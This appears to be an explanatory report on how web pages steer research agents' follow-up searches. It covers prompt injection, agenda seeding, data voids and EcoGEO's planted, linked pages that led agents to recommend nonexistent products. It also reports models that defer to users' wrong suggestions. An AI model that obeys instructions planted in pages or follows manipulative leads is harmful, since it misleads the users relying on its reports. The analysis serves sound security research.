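# Should research agents let retrieved content decide what they search for next?

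## How does a research agent decide what to search for next?

A research agent is a language model that searches the web, reads the results and searches again, over several rounds, before it writes an answer or a report. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer such agents for long reports under the name "deep research". Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Security of Deep Research Agents* that these agents can cover hundreds of web pages in a few minutes to a few tens of minutes.

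The user supplies one question, the root question. The agent writes nearly all the searches itself, partly in response to pages it has just read. This lets it find things the user didn't know how to ask for, but it also gives anyone who publishes or edits a page some influence over where the agent looks next. This report calls that influence steering, whether it helps, happens by accident or serves somebody's interest.

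In the basic form of an older design, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches once, with the user's question or a rewording of it, and the model answers from the passages it gets. A bad passage can spoil the answer, but it can't change the search because the search is already over. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, call a system agentic when the model can change the search path during the run because of what it has found. By their definition, a pipeline that a programmer has written to always search three times isn't agentic.

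### The loop

Suppose someone asks a research agent what is killing the ash trees on their street and whether the trees can be saved. The agent first writes out its reasoning about what it needs to know, then writes a query. A search tool returns a ranked list of results. The agent reads some of them and keeps either their text or its own notes. It then reasons again, using the question and what it has kept, and either issues a follow-up query or stops and writes the report. A follow-up query is any search the agent makes after reading at least one result. The agent's trajectory is the full record of its queries, results, notes and decisions.

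*Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) describes a deliberately small agent in which these steps are easy to see. One tool fetches up to 1,000 ranked documents but gives the model only the top five excerpts. Another lets the model browse further down the list, and a third opens a document. With GPT-5.5 as the model, the search tool returned 94.7% of the documents that the test questions required. The model browsed excerpts of 73.6% of those documents and opened or cited 58.9%. A useful page can therefore be missed at several stages before it affects a query.

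The difference from RAG is easy to write down. Let x be the root question, q a query, D the documents a search returns, and R the search engine. A system that retrieves once computes

D = R(x), answer = π(x, D),

where π is the language model. For agents, Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026), in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, give a formula which, with the root question written out separately, comes to

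qₜ₊₁ ~ π( · | x, f(Hₜ) ), Hₜ = (τ₁, q₁, D₁, …, τₜ, qₜ, Dₜ).

Here τ is the agent's reasoning in each round and H is the history so far. The sign ~ means that the model draws the query from a probability distribution, so two runs on the same question can produce different queries at the first step. The history grows with every search but the root question doesn't, so by the tenth round the question may be a very small part of the model's input.

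The function f stands for whatever the agent keeps of that history, which may be all the text or only a summary. A lead is a name, term, claim or criterion that the agent takes from a page and uses in a later query. An agent that keeps only a summary can use a lead only if the summary includes it, and the summary might not record who published the lead. Some agents also draft an outline or part of the report between searches, so a page that changes the outline can affect several later queries.

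An agent stops searching when the model decides to or when it reaches a set limit. Hsu and his co-authors give their agent 300 seconds and shut off its tools after 70% of that time. *Harness-1* (2026) allows at most 40 turns and tells the agent to wrap up as its working memory fills. Soudani and colleagues examined the intermediate steps of seven agents and found that, when left to decide for themselves, most kept searching long after new searches had stopped helping. In one run, the answer was available at round 8, but the agent didn't give it until round 23. The fifteen extra rounds cost money, and in each one a retrieved page could have redirected the search.

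### Where the words of a query come from

The words in a query can come from the user, the model's training, or the pages the model has read. Here is an invented run on the ash trees.

| Query | From the user | From the model's own knowledge | From pages read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. ash trees street dying causes | ash trees, street, dying (for "killing") | causes | nothing yet |
| 2. emerald ash borer signs | ash | emerald … borer, signs | nothing |
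| 3. emerald ash borer emamectin benzoate injection cost | ash | emerald … borer, cost | emamectin benzoate, injection |

The emerald ash borer is a beetle, and emamectin benzoate is an insecticide that tree surgeons inject into the trunk. The user had not heard of either. The table lists the model as the source of the beetle's name because, in this run, the model mentioned it in its reasoning before reading anything. If one of the first results had also mentioned the beetle, someone who could see only the queries and results might just as reasonably have named the page as the source.

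That is roughly the position of Ning, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*. They analysed 14.44 million search requests that outside agents sent to DeepResearchGym between June and December 2025. DeepResearchGym is an open search service that runs over fixed copies of the web. Software grouped the requests into 3.97 million sessions, each meant to correspond to one research task. Nearly half the sessions have a single query, and 90% of the rest have ten or fewer.

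To see how far earlier results show up in later queries, the researchers defined a Context-driven Term Adoption Rate, or CTAR. For a step from query k to query k+1, take the words that are new:

Nₖ = words in qₖ₊₁ that are not in qₖ.

Then collect all the words in the documents that the searches up to step k returned, and call that set Cₖ. The rate is the share of new words that occur in it:

CTARₖ = |Nₖ ∩ Cₖ| / |Nₖ|.

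The rate excludes common words such as "the" and counts only exact matches. In the step from query 2 to query 3 above, the new words are "emamectin", "benzoate", "injection" and "cost". If the pages contain the first three but not "cost", the rate is 75%.

Across the steps in the sample, an average of 54.35% of the new query words were traceable to earlier results. Counting only the most recent search's results lowered the average to 48.54%, so most of the overlap was with what the agent had just retrieved. When an agent narrowed its query, 78% of the new words were traceable to earlier results, compared with 21% when it only rephrased the query. The figure for rephrasings is low partly because a step that adds no new words scores zero. Rephrasings make up almost a third of all steps, and excluding them raises the average to about 70%, based on the study's own figures.

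These matches don't establish that the pages caused the queries. A query word can match a page because the page suggested it, because the model already knew it, or because long documents contain many words. The study gives no baseline for how often new query words would appear in unrelated documents. The researchers also couldn't see the agents' prompts or the user's original question, which seems the more serious gap. If a user asks about five things and the agent searches for them one at a time, the words in the second search are new compared with the first and may well appear in the first search's results, even though they came from the user. The measure can also miss a page's influence when the agent paraphrases it. Ning and colleagues are careful to call the measure an audit signal. The requests came from only 558 internet addresses, so a few heavy users could account for much of the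 pattern.

Researchers who could see the models' reasoning found a different pattern. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traces the key information in each query to where it first appeared. More than half the queries started from something in the model's own reasoning, and the share passed 60% in later rounds. The questions came from a benchmark on which some models do well from memory, which probably inflates the figure. Retrieved pages still affected the answers. One model, MiniMax M2.5, got 44.5% of questions right without search, but only 8.0% with search after the experimenters removed every document that supported the right answer. The remaining pages led it to abandon correct answers it already had.

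Ordinary chatbots seem to rely less on search results when choosing their next query. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users. On ChatGPT and Claude, most new query words came from the conversation itself, even after the first search, and search results contributed only marginally. On Grok, results contributed a meaningful share. Grok also searched most, averaging 4.6 queries per prompt, compared with 3.1 for ChatGPT and 1.8 for Claude. With so few queries, results have little chance to influence later searches. The researchers also note that they can't cleanly separate what came from retrieved text from what came from the model's training.

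So pages plausibly supply a good part of the vocabulary in longer runs, but the 54% does not measure the share of searches that pages control. To find out what one page caused, a researcher would have to rerun the agent without that page.

### Choosing queries without a plan

Many research agents choose queries without a written plan or programmed rules. They learn to do this through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method called Search-R1, in which the model alternates between reasoning and searching and is scored at the end on whether its final answer is correct. In the version *KnowGPO* (2026) describes, the model makes several attempts at the same question. Each attempt scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,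 and training reinforces the choices made in attempts that beat the group's average. Over many questions, the model learns which names from a document to put in the next query, when to narrow the search, and when to abandon a line of inquiry.

The weakness is that one score covers the whole run. If an agent searches six times and then answers correctly, all six queries share the credit, even if one was useless or prompted by a misleading page. Tang and colleagues regard this as a central problem for learned search. Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Plan Before Search* how, as a result, an agent without a plan can form each query in reaction to the last documents, accumulate half-relevant material, and drift away from the root question. They instead train agents to list sub-questions before the first search.

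The training material probably matters too. Search-R1 was trained on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, where hardly anyone can have written a page to mislead a search agent. Such training rewards following leads and gives an agent almost no chance to learn when to ignore one.

### Instructions and information

A web page can redirect an agent's next query by including an instruction, such as a hidden line telling any AI reader to look up a particular tree surgeon. This is called prompt injection. The agent should ignore the instruction because a web page has no authority over it. Developers try to enforce this by marking retrieved text as data, or by training models to follow instructions only from the user and the developer.

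A page can also redirect the next query with a statement rather than an order. An agent that reads "Emamectin benzoate kills the larvae" and then searches for the insecticide is doing its job. Such a page may be a bridge document, which doesn't answer the question but supplies the term the next search needs.

A false or self-interested statement can shape the next query in the same way. If the page had named a worthless product as the standard treatment, the third query would have looked just as sensible. Luo and colleagues point out that defences built on separating instructions from data assume that the attack contains an instruction. These defences can't catch a page that only makes claims. Agenda seeding exploits this by planting a new criterion for the agent to look up and judge by. A rule against taking any direction from pages would stop that, but it would also turn the agent back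 into a system that searches once.

### Who can reach the agent

How much an outsider can do depends on where they can put their text. Luo and colleagues rank attackers by capability, and three of their levels concern people who place content in the agent's path. (The others cover malicious users, eavesdroppers and whoever controls the search infrastructure.)

At C1, the lowest of the three levels, an outsider can publish pages but doesn't know what the user asked and can't control the ranking. A planted page therefore has to rank high enough on its own to appear in the results. The loop makes this easier because the page can match any query the agent writes along the way, not just the root question.

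C2 is an outsider's ability to edit a page that agents already read, such as a forum thread, a question-and-answer site or an encyclopedia entry. The outsider's text benefits from the page's existing ranking and reputation, so a filter against new or obscure websites doesn't help. WARP, an attack in Luo and colleagues' review, needs to change only about 13 words on such a page.

At C3 the outsider can insert an entry directly into the search results through an advertising slot, a compromised search proxy or a malicious search tool. Researchers often test agents this way because it is convenient. SafeSearch, for instance, adds one unreliable website to a list of real results. A single entry may not be enough against an agent that follows up and cross-checks, so another study, Breadcrumbing, assumes an attacker who can add an entry to the results of every query in the run.

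What an attack's success rate means depends on these levels. A C3 experiment begins after the agent has received the planted page, and getting it there is the hardest step for a C1 attacker. A high success rate in a C3 experiment is therefore evidence of how the agent responds to a planted page, but not of how often it would encounter one. Luo and colleagues ask that studies report both the level and what the attacker knows, because success rates from different set-ups can't otherwise be compared.

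## What does an agent gain by following leads in the pages it reads?

Someone asks a research agent which party the sixth governor of Hawaii belonged to, and adds that this governor passed bills on global warming. One page in the first set of results lists Linda Lingle as the sixth governor, from 2002 to 2010, but doesn't include her party or mention the bills. The agent can now search for Lingle by name, and that search returns a page with her party.

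The example comes from *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026). The case for letting pages guide the search rests on questions like this one, where the second query depends on a name that the first search has to find. An agent that took no search terms from the pages it read would have to guess the name from memory, or keep rephrasing the question, hoping that one page held the whole answer.

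Human researchers also follow leads. *The design of browsing and berrypicking techniques for the online search interface* (Bates, 1989) describes people following a footnote to a book and the book to an author, with each find changing what they looked for next. Bates called this berrypicking because the useful pieces are scattered and the searcher collects them one at a time. The retrieval systems of her day assumed that the user's need stayed fixed. Some could adjust a query after the user marked the first results as good or bad, but only to match the same need better. Bates thought the need itself often changes. That change is fine for people following their own interests, but a research agent works for someone else, whose question stays the same.

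Search engines have long automated a small part of this. In one common form of query expansion, the system assumes its top few results are relevant, adds their most distinctive words to the query and searches again. The known failure is query drift. If someone who wants an ash tree removed searches for "ash removal cost" and the top results are about fireplaces, the system may add "fireplace" and "vacuum", which moves the second search further from trees. An agent can do better because it reads the results before choosing its next words, though it can still drift if it misjudges a page. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) suggests that query expansion may matter less for agents, which already write fuller queries than people do.

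### Deleting a page and rerunning the search

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested how much individual paragraphs matter by deleting them one at a time. Their agent used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test set whose questions usually need facts from two Wikipedia articles. It could search at most four times and saw up to ten paragraphs per search. For each paragraph the agent had read, the researchers went back to the step where it read it, removed the paragraph and let the agent continue from there, with all earlier steps unchanged. This is a stronger test than the word matching that Ning and colleagues used.

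The researchers compared each rerun with the original in three ways:

answer = F1(original) − F1(rerun)

next query = nDCG@10(original) − nDCG@10(rerun)

effort = turns(rerun) − turns(original)

F1 measures how far the agent's answer overlaps with the correct one. nDCG@10 measures how well the next query brings the paragraphs needed to answer the question into the top ten results. A positive difference means the deleted paragraph had been helping. The researchers rescaled each difference to run from 0 to 1 and added them up. A paragraph that makes no difference scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4, and a paragraph with a higher score counts as useful to the run.

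They also measured whether each paragraph was useful on its own by giving a model only the question and that paragraph and checking whether its answer improved. Across 23,322 observations, the two kinds of usefulness were practically uncorrelated (rank correlation −0.026).

| | Helped the run | Didn't help the run |
|---|---|---|
| Useful on its own | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Not useful on its own | 35.7% | 61.0% |

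The authors count the 35.7% as bridge documents. If that is right, a search engine that ranks pages by how well they answer the question has little basis for finding the ones that move a search forward.

They also looked at which names the agent carried into its next query. Names concentrated in the paragraphs needed to answer the question appeared there 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in other paragraphs, or 4.02 times as often. The ratio drops to 1.77 when partial matches, such as a surname alone, are counted. The agent was evidently not picking names at random. But the measure, as they describe it, doesn't exclude names already in the question, such as "Hawaii", which could raise the ratio even if the agent learned nothing from the pages it read.

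The 35.7% figure should be read with even more caution. Only 3.3% of the paragraphs were useful on their own, while 36.9% helped the run. If the two properties were unrelated, about 35.6% of the paragraphs (96.7% × 36.9%) would still count as bridge documents. The paper acknowledges this and treats the figure as largely a restatement of the near-zero correlation. Replacing the stand-alone test with two search-engine relevance scores gave 27.2%, after excluding the 59% of observations on which those scores disagreed.

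The scoring is also generous, since a paragraph gains 0.2 for saving the agent one turn but loses only 0.15 for lowering the answer's F1 score by 0.3. On average, deleting a paragraph very slightly improved both the answer and the next query, and added 0.13 turns. The researchers report no reruns with nothing deleted, so it is hard to tell how many of the small differences are due to chance. Noise would also push the correlation towards zero.

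A paragraph could also count as a bridge document without supplying a search term. When the authors tested whether the names that agents carried forward came especially from bridge documents, the result changed direction between the pilot and the full sample, and they call it inconclusive. Removing pages one at a time also misses any lead that two pages share. In the Lingle example, the authors mention elsewhere that the agent also read at the first step that Lingle was Hawaii's first Republican governor since 1962, so deleting the other page might have changed nothing.

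The study is probably biased against following leads, because the researchers kept only questions for which a search on the question itself found all the necessary articles within the first 50 results. This excluded the questions where that search fails, which are the ones that most need a bridge document.

The study gives reasonable evidence that a page's text, judged alone, is a poor guide to its value in a search. It gives much weaker evidence of how often pages work as the Lingle page does, and it doesn't test larger models, longer runs or the open web. The deletion method may be its more useful contribution. The method could also serve as a defence by checking whether a search depends on one page, although rerunning the search for every page would take a lot of compute.

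### Getting the same pages back

Agents that keep their queries close to earlier ones see fewer and fewer new documents. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ITER*, analysed 26,482 runs of Tongyi-DeepResearch, an open research agent, with four different search tools. Each search returned ten documents. On average, 7.6 of them were new at the second search, 6.6 at the third, and 3.9 from the eighth onward.

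The queries had changed only slightly. On a scale where 1 means that two queries have the same meaning, consecutive queries averaged 0.657, compared with 0.237 for queries from unrelated runs. More than half the documents the agent had already opened came back in a later search, often in first place.

Some of this repetition is useful. The researchers also ran the agent with a search tool that listed repeated results separately. In the runs that ended with a correct answer, about 27% of the useful visits were to documents the agent had skipped when an earlier search returned them. The number of new documents may also fall because there are only so many pages on a narrow topic. The analysis didn't include a comparison with agents that followed more leads, so it can't establish that following more would have helped.

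Chen and colleagues' remedy is a search tool that receives the current query along with the root question, the agent's latest reasoning and its earlier queries. They trained it to give lower ranks to pages the agent has already used. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, the agent's success rate was 49.2%, compared with 45.3% when the tool received only the current query. Adding the pages the agent had visited to the tool's input made the tool worse at finding evidence, which counts against feeding page text straight into the search. In the version that worked, the pages influenced the search only through the agent's reasoning and queries.

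*Harness-Search* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that, after five searches in a row, must sort what it has found and then either change direction or propose to stop. A separate model call checks whether the evidence supports an answer. If it doesn't, the agent searches next for what is missing. The researchers found that several competing agents increasingly returned to the wording of their first search, while their own agent kept moving away from it.

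With the same underlying model, the agent from Wang and colleagues also retained 57.8% of the documents needed for BrowseComp-Plus questions, against 29.9% for the best competing agent. One competitor, AgenticRAG, covered 29.8% of the evidence by turn 4 and never improved. Wang and colleagues' agent had covered only 2.4% by then but reached 65.6% by turn 32. It used about three times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process).

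Changing direction explains only part of the gain. Removing the component that plans new directions lowered performance by 5.2 percentage points, while removing the one that manages the agent's memory lowered it by 13.1. When the checker sent the agent back to look for missing documents, the agent found at least one of them only about a fifth of the time.

A query can look very different from the first one and still help answer the root question. "Linda Lingle political party" shares few words with a query about Hawaii's sixth governor and global warming bills, but it is much closer to an answer.

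### If pages don't choose the query, the model does

An agent that ignores leads has to take its search terms from the user or from the model's memory. If the model correctly recalls Lingle, the agent can skip the first search. But if it instead recalls Ben Cayetano, her predecessor, the agent will search for his party and find accurate pages identifying him as a Democrat, with nothing in them to reveal the mistake.

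People have a version of this problem. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. People who thought caffeine was healthy were somewhat more likely to search for its benefits, and the pattern held for topics such as nuclear energy and crime. The correlations between belief and search direction ranged from 0.13 to 0.34. In a study where participants chose a food or drink to look up, only 8% said they were trying to confirm what they thought.

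When the researchers randomly assigned people to search for either benefits or risks, the search terms themselves affected what people came to believe. Asking people to do a second search didn't weaken the link between their beliefs before and after, though that test had only 130 participants. Showing people broader results did change their beliefs. If agents are similar, more searching won't correct a slanted start unless the results contain something the agent wouldn't have searched for and the agent follows it up.

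*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested ten models on small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so that the models couldn't rely on memory. In one test, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. Accuracy fell by 43.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because their searches stopped finding documents that supported the right answer. Three Claude models had no detectable loss.

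The search tool matched keywords, so a query with the wrong name would tend to return documents about the wrong person even if the model didn't believe the suggestion. The effect was also weaker and less consistent when the models proposed their own hypotheses. The large losses are therefore better evidence about deference to users than about beliefs from training.

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested wrong beliefs closer to the model's own. They collected wrong answers that each model gave without searching, then inserted them into the conversation as things the model had already said. This lowered one model's accuracy (Nemotron's) by 16.1 percentage points, even when its input included passages containing the right answer. In a separate test with search, the researchers put a page containing the answer at the top of the first results,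 but the agents often didn't open it. Putting the decisive passage directly into the model's input worked far better, so a page can correct a wrong belief if the agent reads it. Compared with a neutral passage, the decisive passage raised accuracy by 51 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron, on about 25 questions each.

Reading may not be enough either. In *LiveBrowseComp*, agents that retrieved a document supporting the right answer used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. The paper also presents 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Every model got fewer than 2% right without search. With search, the models still scored roughly 25 to 40 points lower than on an older set, although human searchers found the two sets about equally hard. An agent that can't recall the next name to search for has to find it on a page, and the agents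 in this test did considerably worse when they had to do that.

### What a bad lead costs

Following pages can lead an agent to wrong answers even when nobody is trying to mislead it. Xiao and Yu swapped two documents on the first page of results so that the one supporting a wrong answer came first. In the nine models with a detectable effect, the swap raised the rate of the wrong answer by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the evidence at once instead of searching for it, order had no detectable effect in nine of the ten.

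A bad lead can also be hard to abandon. The researchers gave agents a record of ten earlier search steps, either down a dead end or through irrelevant documents. Qwen3-Next moved to a productive line of search 87% of the time after the irrelevant documents, but only 23.5% of the time after the dead end. Seven other models had smaller drops, between 3.6 and 17.4 points, and one had none.

Agents occasionally get stuck like this on ordinary web questions too. In *Lost in the Maze*, Yen, Lee and colleagues (2025) classified the failures of four agent designs on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions. In 7% to 10% of runs, at least half the queries pursued one wrong candidate. Queries too generic to narrow the search were a much more common problem, affecting 34% to 59% of runs.

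In one example from Yen and colleagues, the right answer was a Kenyan actor, but the agent was still looking for actresses from the Philippines at its 49th query. The question as they print it doesn't mention the Philippines. The agent used the word "filipina" in its first query, before it had read any pages.

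## How do publishers steer people's searches, and does the same work on agents?

Search-engine optimization (SEO) means writing and linking web pages so that a search engine ranks them higher. Search engines judge how well a page suits a query by its title and text, the wording of links to it, and how earlier searchers behaved. Publishers can change most of these. They care about rank because few people look far down the list. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) reports that fewer than 3% of Bing queries lead to the second page of results.

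Publishers can also influence the words people search for. A tree-care company probably can't outrank university websites for "ash tree dying". But if it invents a name for its treatment and gets people to search for that name, it will have almost no competition in the results.

### Owning a search term

Golebiewski, who worked on Bing, and boyd call a search term for which little or no good material exists a data void. One of their examples is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. Google and Bing both showed counts of tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page was mostly filler from websites that generate a page for every town in the country. Someone who wrote a few new pages about the town could reach the first page fairly easily. They would then need to get people to search for it, perhaps by mentioning the town on talk radio or editing Wikipedia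 to say that somebody came from there.

Some voids open suddenly, as one did after a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017. Hardly anyone had searched for the town before. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit had falsely tied the town and the gunman to Antifa, a loose far-left movement, and the claim had reached the first page of search results. *Newsweek* then ran a headline that attributed the claim to far-right media, but search engines cut the headline short, so searchers saw the claim without the attribution.

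Other voids are deliberate. In a later edition of the report, Golebiewski and boyd describe "strategic new terms", which manipulators coin, surround with their own pages and then push into the news. New brands had long picked unusual names for a similar reason. But boyd recalls in Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024) that these manipulators were building a collection of material around a term for curious people to explore, rather than promoting one website.

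A planted search term doesn't have to be new. The sociologist Francesca Tripodi told a US Senate subcommittee about an attack ad that accused Ralph Northam, the Democratic candidate for governor of Virginia, of approving $1.4 million for a fake Chinese company. In January 2018, a Google search for "Northam fake Chinese company" returned conservative commentary and an assessment by FactCheck.org. Adding "$1.4 million" to the search returned only conservative content, starting with an opinion piece by the Republican Governors Association. Anyone who searched with the figure from the ad would have missed the fact-check. This is one pair of searches, and Tripodi doesn't report how many voters used the figure. Her research was about Republican voters, so it doesn't show whether other political groups do this less.

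Getting people to use a phrase can take years. In *Data Voids and Echo Chambers* (Tripodi and Moeller, 2025), Tripodi traces searches for "stop the steal" from a small rise before the 2016 US election, through another around the 2018 elections, to a peak before the 2020 election. She argues that filling the web with pages isn't enough, and that propagandists also rely on podcasts, radio and television to make people curious.

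Publishers can also ask people to search. Robertson, Dunphy and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Search Directives on Social Media*, collected about 1,500 posts that could prompt a search. Many such posts are harmless or commercial, and one of their examples is the US president telling people to Google "COVID test near me". Manipulators can benefit from sending people to a search engine instead of posting a link, because people may trust what they feel they found for themselves and the social network has no link to block. The collection doesn't measure how well the method works, because posts counted if they could prompt a search, whether or not anybody followed them.

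### Checking false news by searching for it

If planted terms work on people, looking up a false story could make them more likely to believe it. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this in five experiments with Americans, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. Participants judged whether recent popular news articles were true, and the researchers encouraged or required some of them to search online first. An article counted as false or misleading if that was the most common rating among professional fact-checkers.

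| Experiment | Set-up | Rise in the chance of rating a false article true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate groups, articles less than 48 hours old | 5.7 points |
| 2 | Same people before and after searching | 7.1 points |
| 3 | As in 2, with the same articles 3 to 6 months later | 6.6 points |
| 4 | As in 2, with new articles about COVID-19 | 6.7 points |
| 5 | Separate groups, searches on Google required and recorded | 10.7 points |

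In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly rated an article false changed their answer to true after searching, compared with 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it true and changed to false. Experiments 2 to 4 had no group that judged the article twice without searching, so second thoughts could explain some of the change. Experiments 1 and 5 don't have that problem, because they randomly assigned people to separate groups.

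The fifth experiment also recorded the top ten Google results that people saw. When they checked a false article, 38% saw at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15% when they checked a true one. People who saw only very reliable sites were no more likely to believe the false article than people who hadn't searched. This fits the idea that unreliable results made people more likely to believe false articles, but doesn't prove it, because the results people saw depended partly on what they typed.

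About 9% of the queries were exact copies of the article's headline or web address. Of these, 77% returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of the other queries. Some of those results were the original article itself, and excluding it lowers the figures to 57% and 18%. Because copied queries were uncommon, they made up only about a quarter of the queries that returned an unreliable site.

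Copying a single word from a false article into a search could be enough to bring up unreliable sites. One such article warned of an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included that phrase, 63% returned an unreliable site, compared with none of those that included "famine" without "engineered" before it. Reliable publishers were writing about famine, but they had little reason to call it engineered.

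Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 15 points in the fifth experiment, so it seems to have made them more trusting in general. Searching doesn't always increase belief in false claims, though. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after searching online. They seem to have doubted the videos before they searched, which may partly explain the different result.

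Agents may well do something similar, though Aslett and colleagues didn't test them. When agents in Ning and colleagues' study narrowed a query, most of the words they added had appeared in earlier results. An agent checking a claim it has read about an "engineered famine" has an obvious reason to search for that exact phrase.

### Writing for AI readers

Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of writing web content so that AI systems find it, cite it or recommend what it promotes. Aggarwal and colleagues introduced it as a research topic in 2023 and, according to Luo and colleagues, reported that rewriting a page could make it up to 40% more visible in AI-generated answers. Most later research studied systems that rank or summarise a set of pages once, without follow-up queries.

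Luo and colleagues also describe work by Nestaas and colleagues, who changed what AI search systems recommended by placing instructions in web pages. Nestaas and colleagues argue that this leaves publishers in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two tree surgeons compete for an AI system's recommendation. If only one manipulates the system, that one gets the customers. If both do, neither has an advantage, both have spent the effort, and the customer gets a less reliable answer. Each is still better off manipulating the system whatever the other does, so even a tree surgeon who would rather not may decide to do it.

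Some publishers have begun to write for AI readers. Khodayari and colleagues (2026) found instructions to AI systems on live websites, mostly in places where human readers wouldn't see them. This is evidence that people are trying to influence AI systems, but it doesn't establish how often they succeed. None of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed tested planted pages against a commercial deep research product through to the final report.

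### A trail of pages about one product

Most GEO research is about improving a single page. In *EcoGEO*, Ye, Mao and colleagues (2026) studied pages that lead an agent to other pages. They invented products such as ClearTone Pulse, a pair of cheap noise-cancelling earbuds. An agent looking for earbuds finds what appears to be a buying guide. The guide recommends ClearTone Pulse and links to supporting pages, including an official product page, a comparison review, an expert article, a news story, a forum thread and a social media post. The researchers based all of them on the same product description, so the pages appear to confirm one another.

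The experiment tested the agents on 64 shopping questions from SafeSearch and 121 from an e-commerce collection. Each agent could make up to five searches and open up to five pages. The first search returned nine real Google results with a planted result in fifth place, and later searches about the general topic worked the same way. If the agent searched for the invented product by name, it got only planted pages, because nobody else had written about the product, so every product name was in effect a data void.

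The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent recommended the invented product. In the middle condition, the researchers optimised six pages separately and didn't link them.

| Model and questions | One plain page | Six separate pages | Buying guide with linked pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, SafeSearch | 35.9 | 39.1 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5.1, e-commerce | 56.2 | 61.2 | 71.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SafeSearch | 40.6 | 48.4 | 56.2 |
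| Claude Sonnet 4.5, e-commerce | 52.9 | 58.7 | 65.3 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B, SafeSearch | 39.1 | 60.9 | 75.0 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B, e-commerce | 61.2 | 70.2 | 74.4 |

Perhaps the most worrying results are in the first column, where agents recommended something that doesn't exist in 36% to 61% of runs with one ordinary product page. The researchers also tried rewriting that page with three GEO methods for GPT-5.1, but none did better than the plain page. The visibility gains from earlier GEO research evidently don't carry over automatically to an agent that compares products over several searches.

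The linked pages did best in all six comparisons, but some of the differences are small. Claude's 7.8-point gain over the separate pages on the SafeSearch questions is five questions out of 64. The researchers didn't repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

The links don't explain the whole effect either. GPT-5.1 opened the buying guide after the first search in 42.2% of SafeSearch runs, compared with 14.1% for the plain product page. A buying guide is an obvious page to open when someone asks for a recommendation. The web address of the guide printed in the paper also resembles the name of Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, which may have made the guide look more trustworthy.

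A further test better isolates the effect of the links. The researchers made GPT-5.1 open the buying guide first, either with or without its links. Adding the links raised recommendations from 76.6% to 89.1% on the SafeSearch questions and from 70.2% to 93.4% on the e-commerce ones. The links therefore had an effect of their own, at least once the agent had opened the guide.

All these figures are for a C3 attacker, who can put an entry directly into the results of every general search. Ye and colleagues deliberately left out the problem of getting the pages ranked.

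### Did the pages change what the agents searched for?

In November 2026, Luo and colleagues reported that no GEO study had tried to promote something by influencing an agent's sub-questions and queries. *EcoGEO*, which came out in May, is a partial counterexample, but it isn't among the studies they reviewed.

Ye and colleagues measured how often an agent went on to search for the invented product by name. With the linked pages, agents did so in 16.5% to 35.9% of runs. In all six comparisons, this rate was higher than with one plain page, by 2.4 to 15.6 percentage points. Compared with six separate pages, the linked pages led to more of these searches in three comparisons and fewer in the other three.

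The links also let agents reach the supporting pages without searching. When the researchers added links to the buying guide, searches for the product name fell from 50% to 46.9% of runs on the SafeSearch questions and from 46.3% to 40.5% on the e-commerce ones, even as recommendations rose. *EcoGEO* therefore provides evidence that promotional pages can influence queries, but much of their effect seems to have come from the pages that agents opened. The experiment wasn't designed to plant a particular query.

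### How agents differ from people

Someone who wants people to search for a phrase may have to repeat it for years and hope they remember it. An agent can search for a phrase moments after reading it, and may make dozens of searches for one question. But even with the linked pages, most runs in *EcoGEO* never included a search for the product name. The agents' instructions to keep their search terms close to the user's question may have reduced the number of these searches.

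Ranking first in the results may matter less with agents than with people, so a publisher who can only reach the bottom of the first page might still do quite well. In *EcoGEO*, GPT-5.1 recommended the invented product in 67.2% of SafeSearch runs when the planted result was fifth or tenth, but in only 50% when it was first. The e-commerce questions had a similar pattern. The researchers don't explain why first place did worse.

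People also bring their experience of publishers to a search. Aslett and colleagues found that searching increased belief in true articles from low-quality sources much more than in true articles from mainstream ones, possibly because people had already made up their minds about the well-known publishers. A language model also learns about well-known publishers in training. But an agent misled by a small website yesterday has no record of it today unless its developers have given it a lasting memory.

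Page design affects people and agents differently too. A person may trust a page because it looks professional, or distrust it because it looks amateurish. The agents in *EcoGEO* received only text, so a publisher could not have influenced them through a page's appearance.

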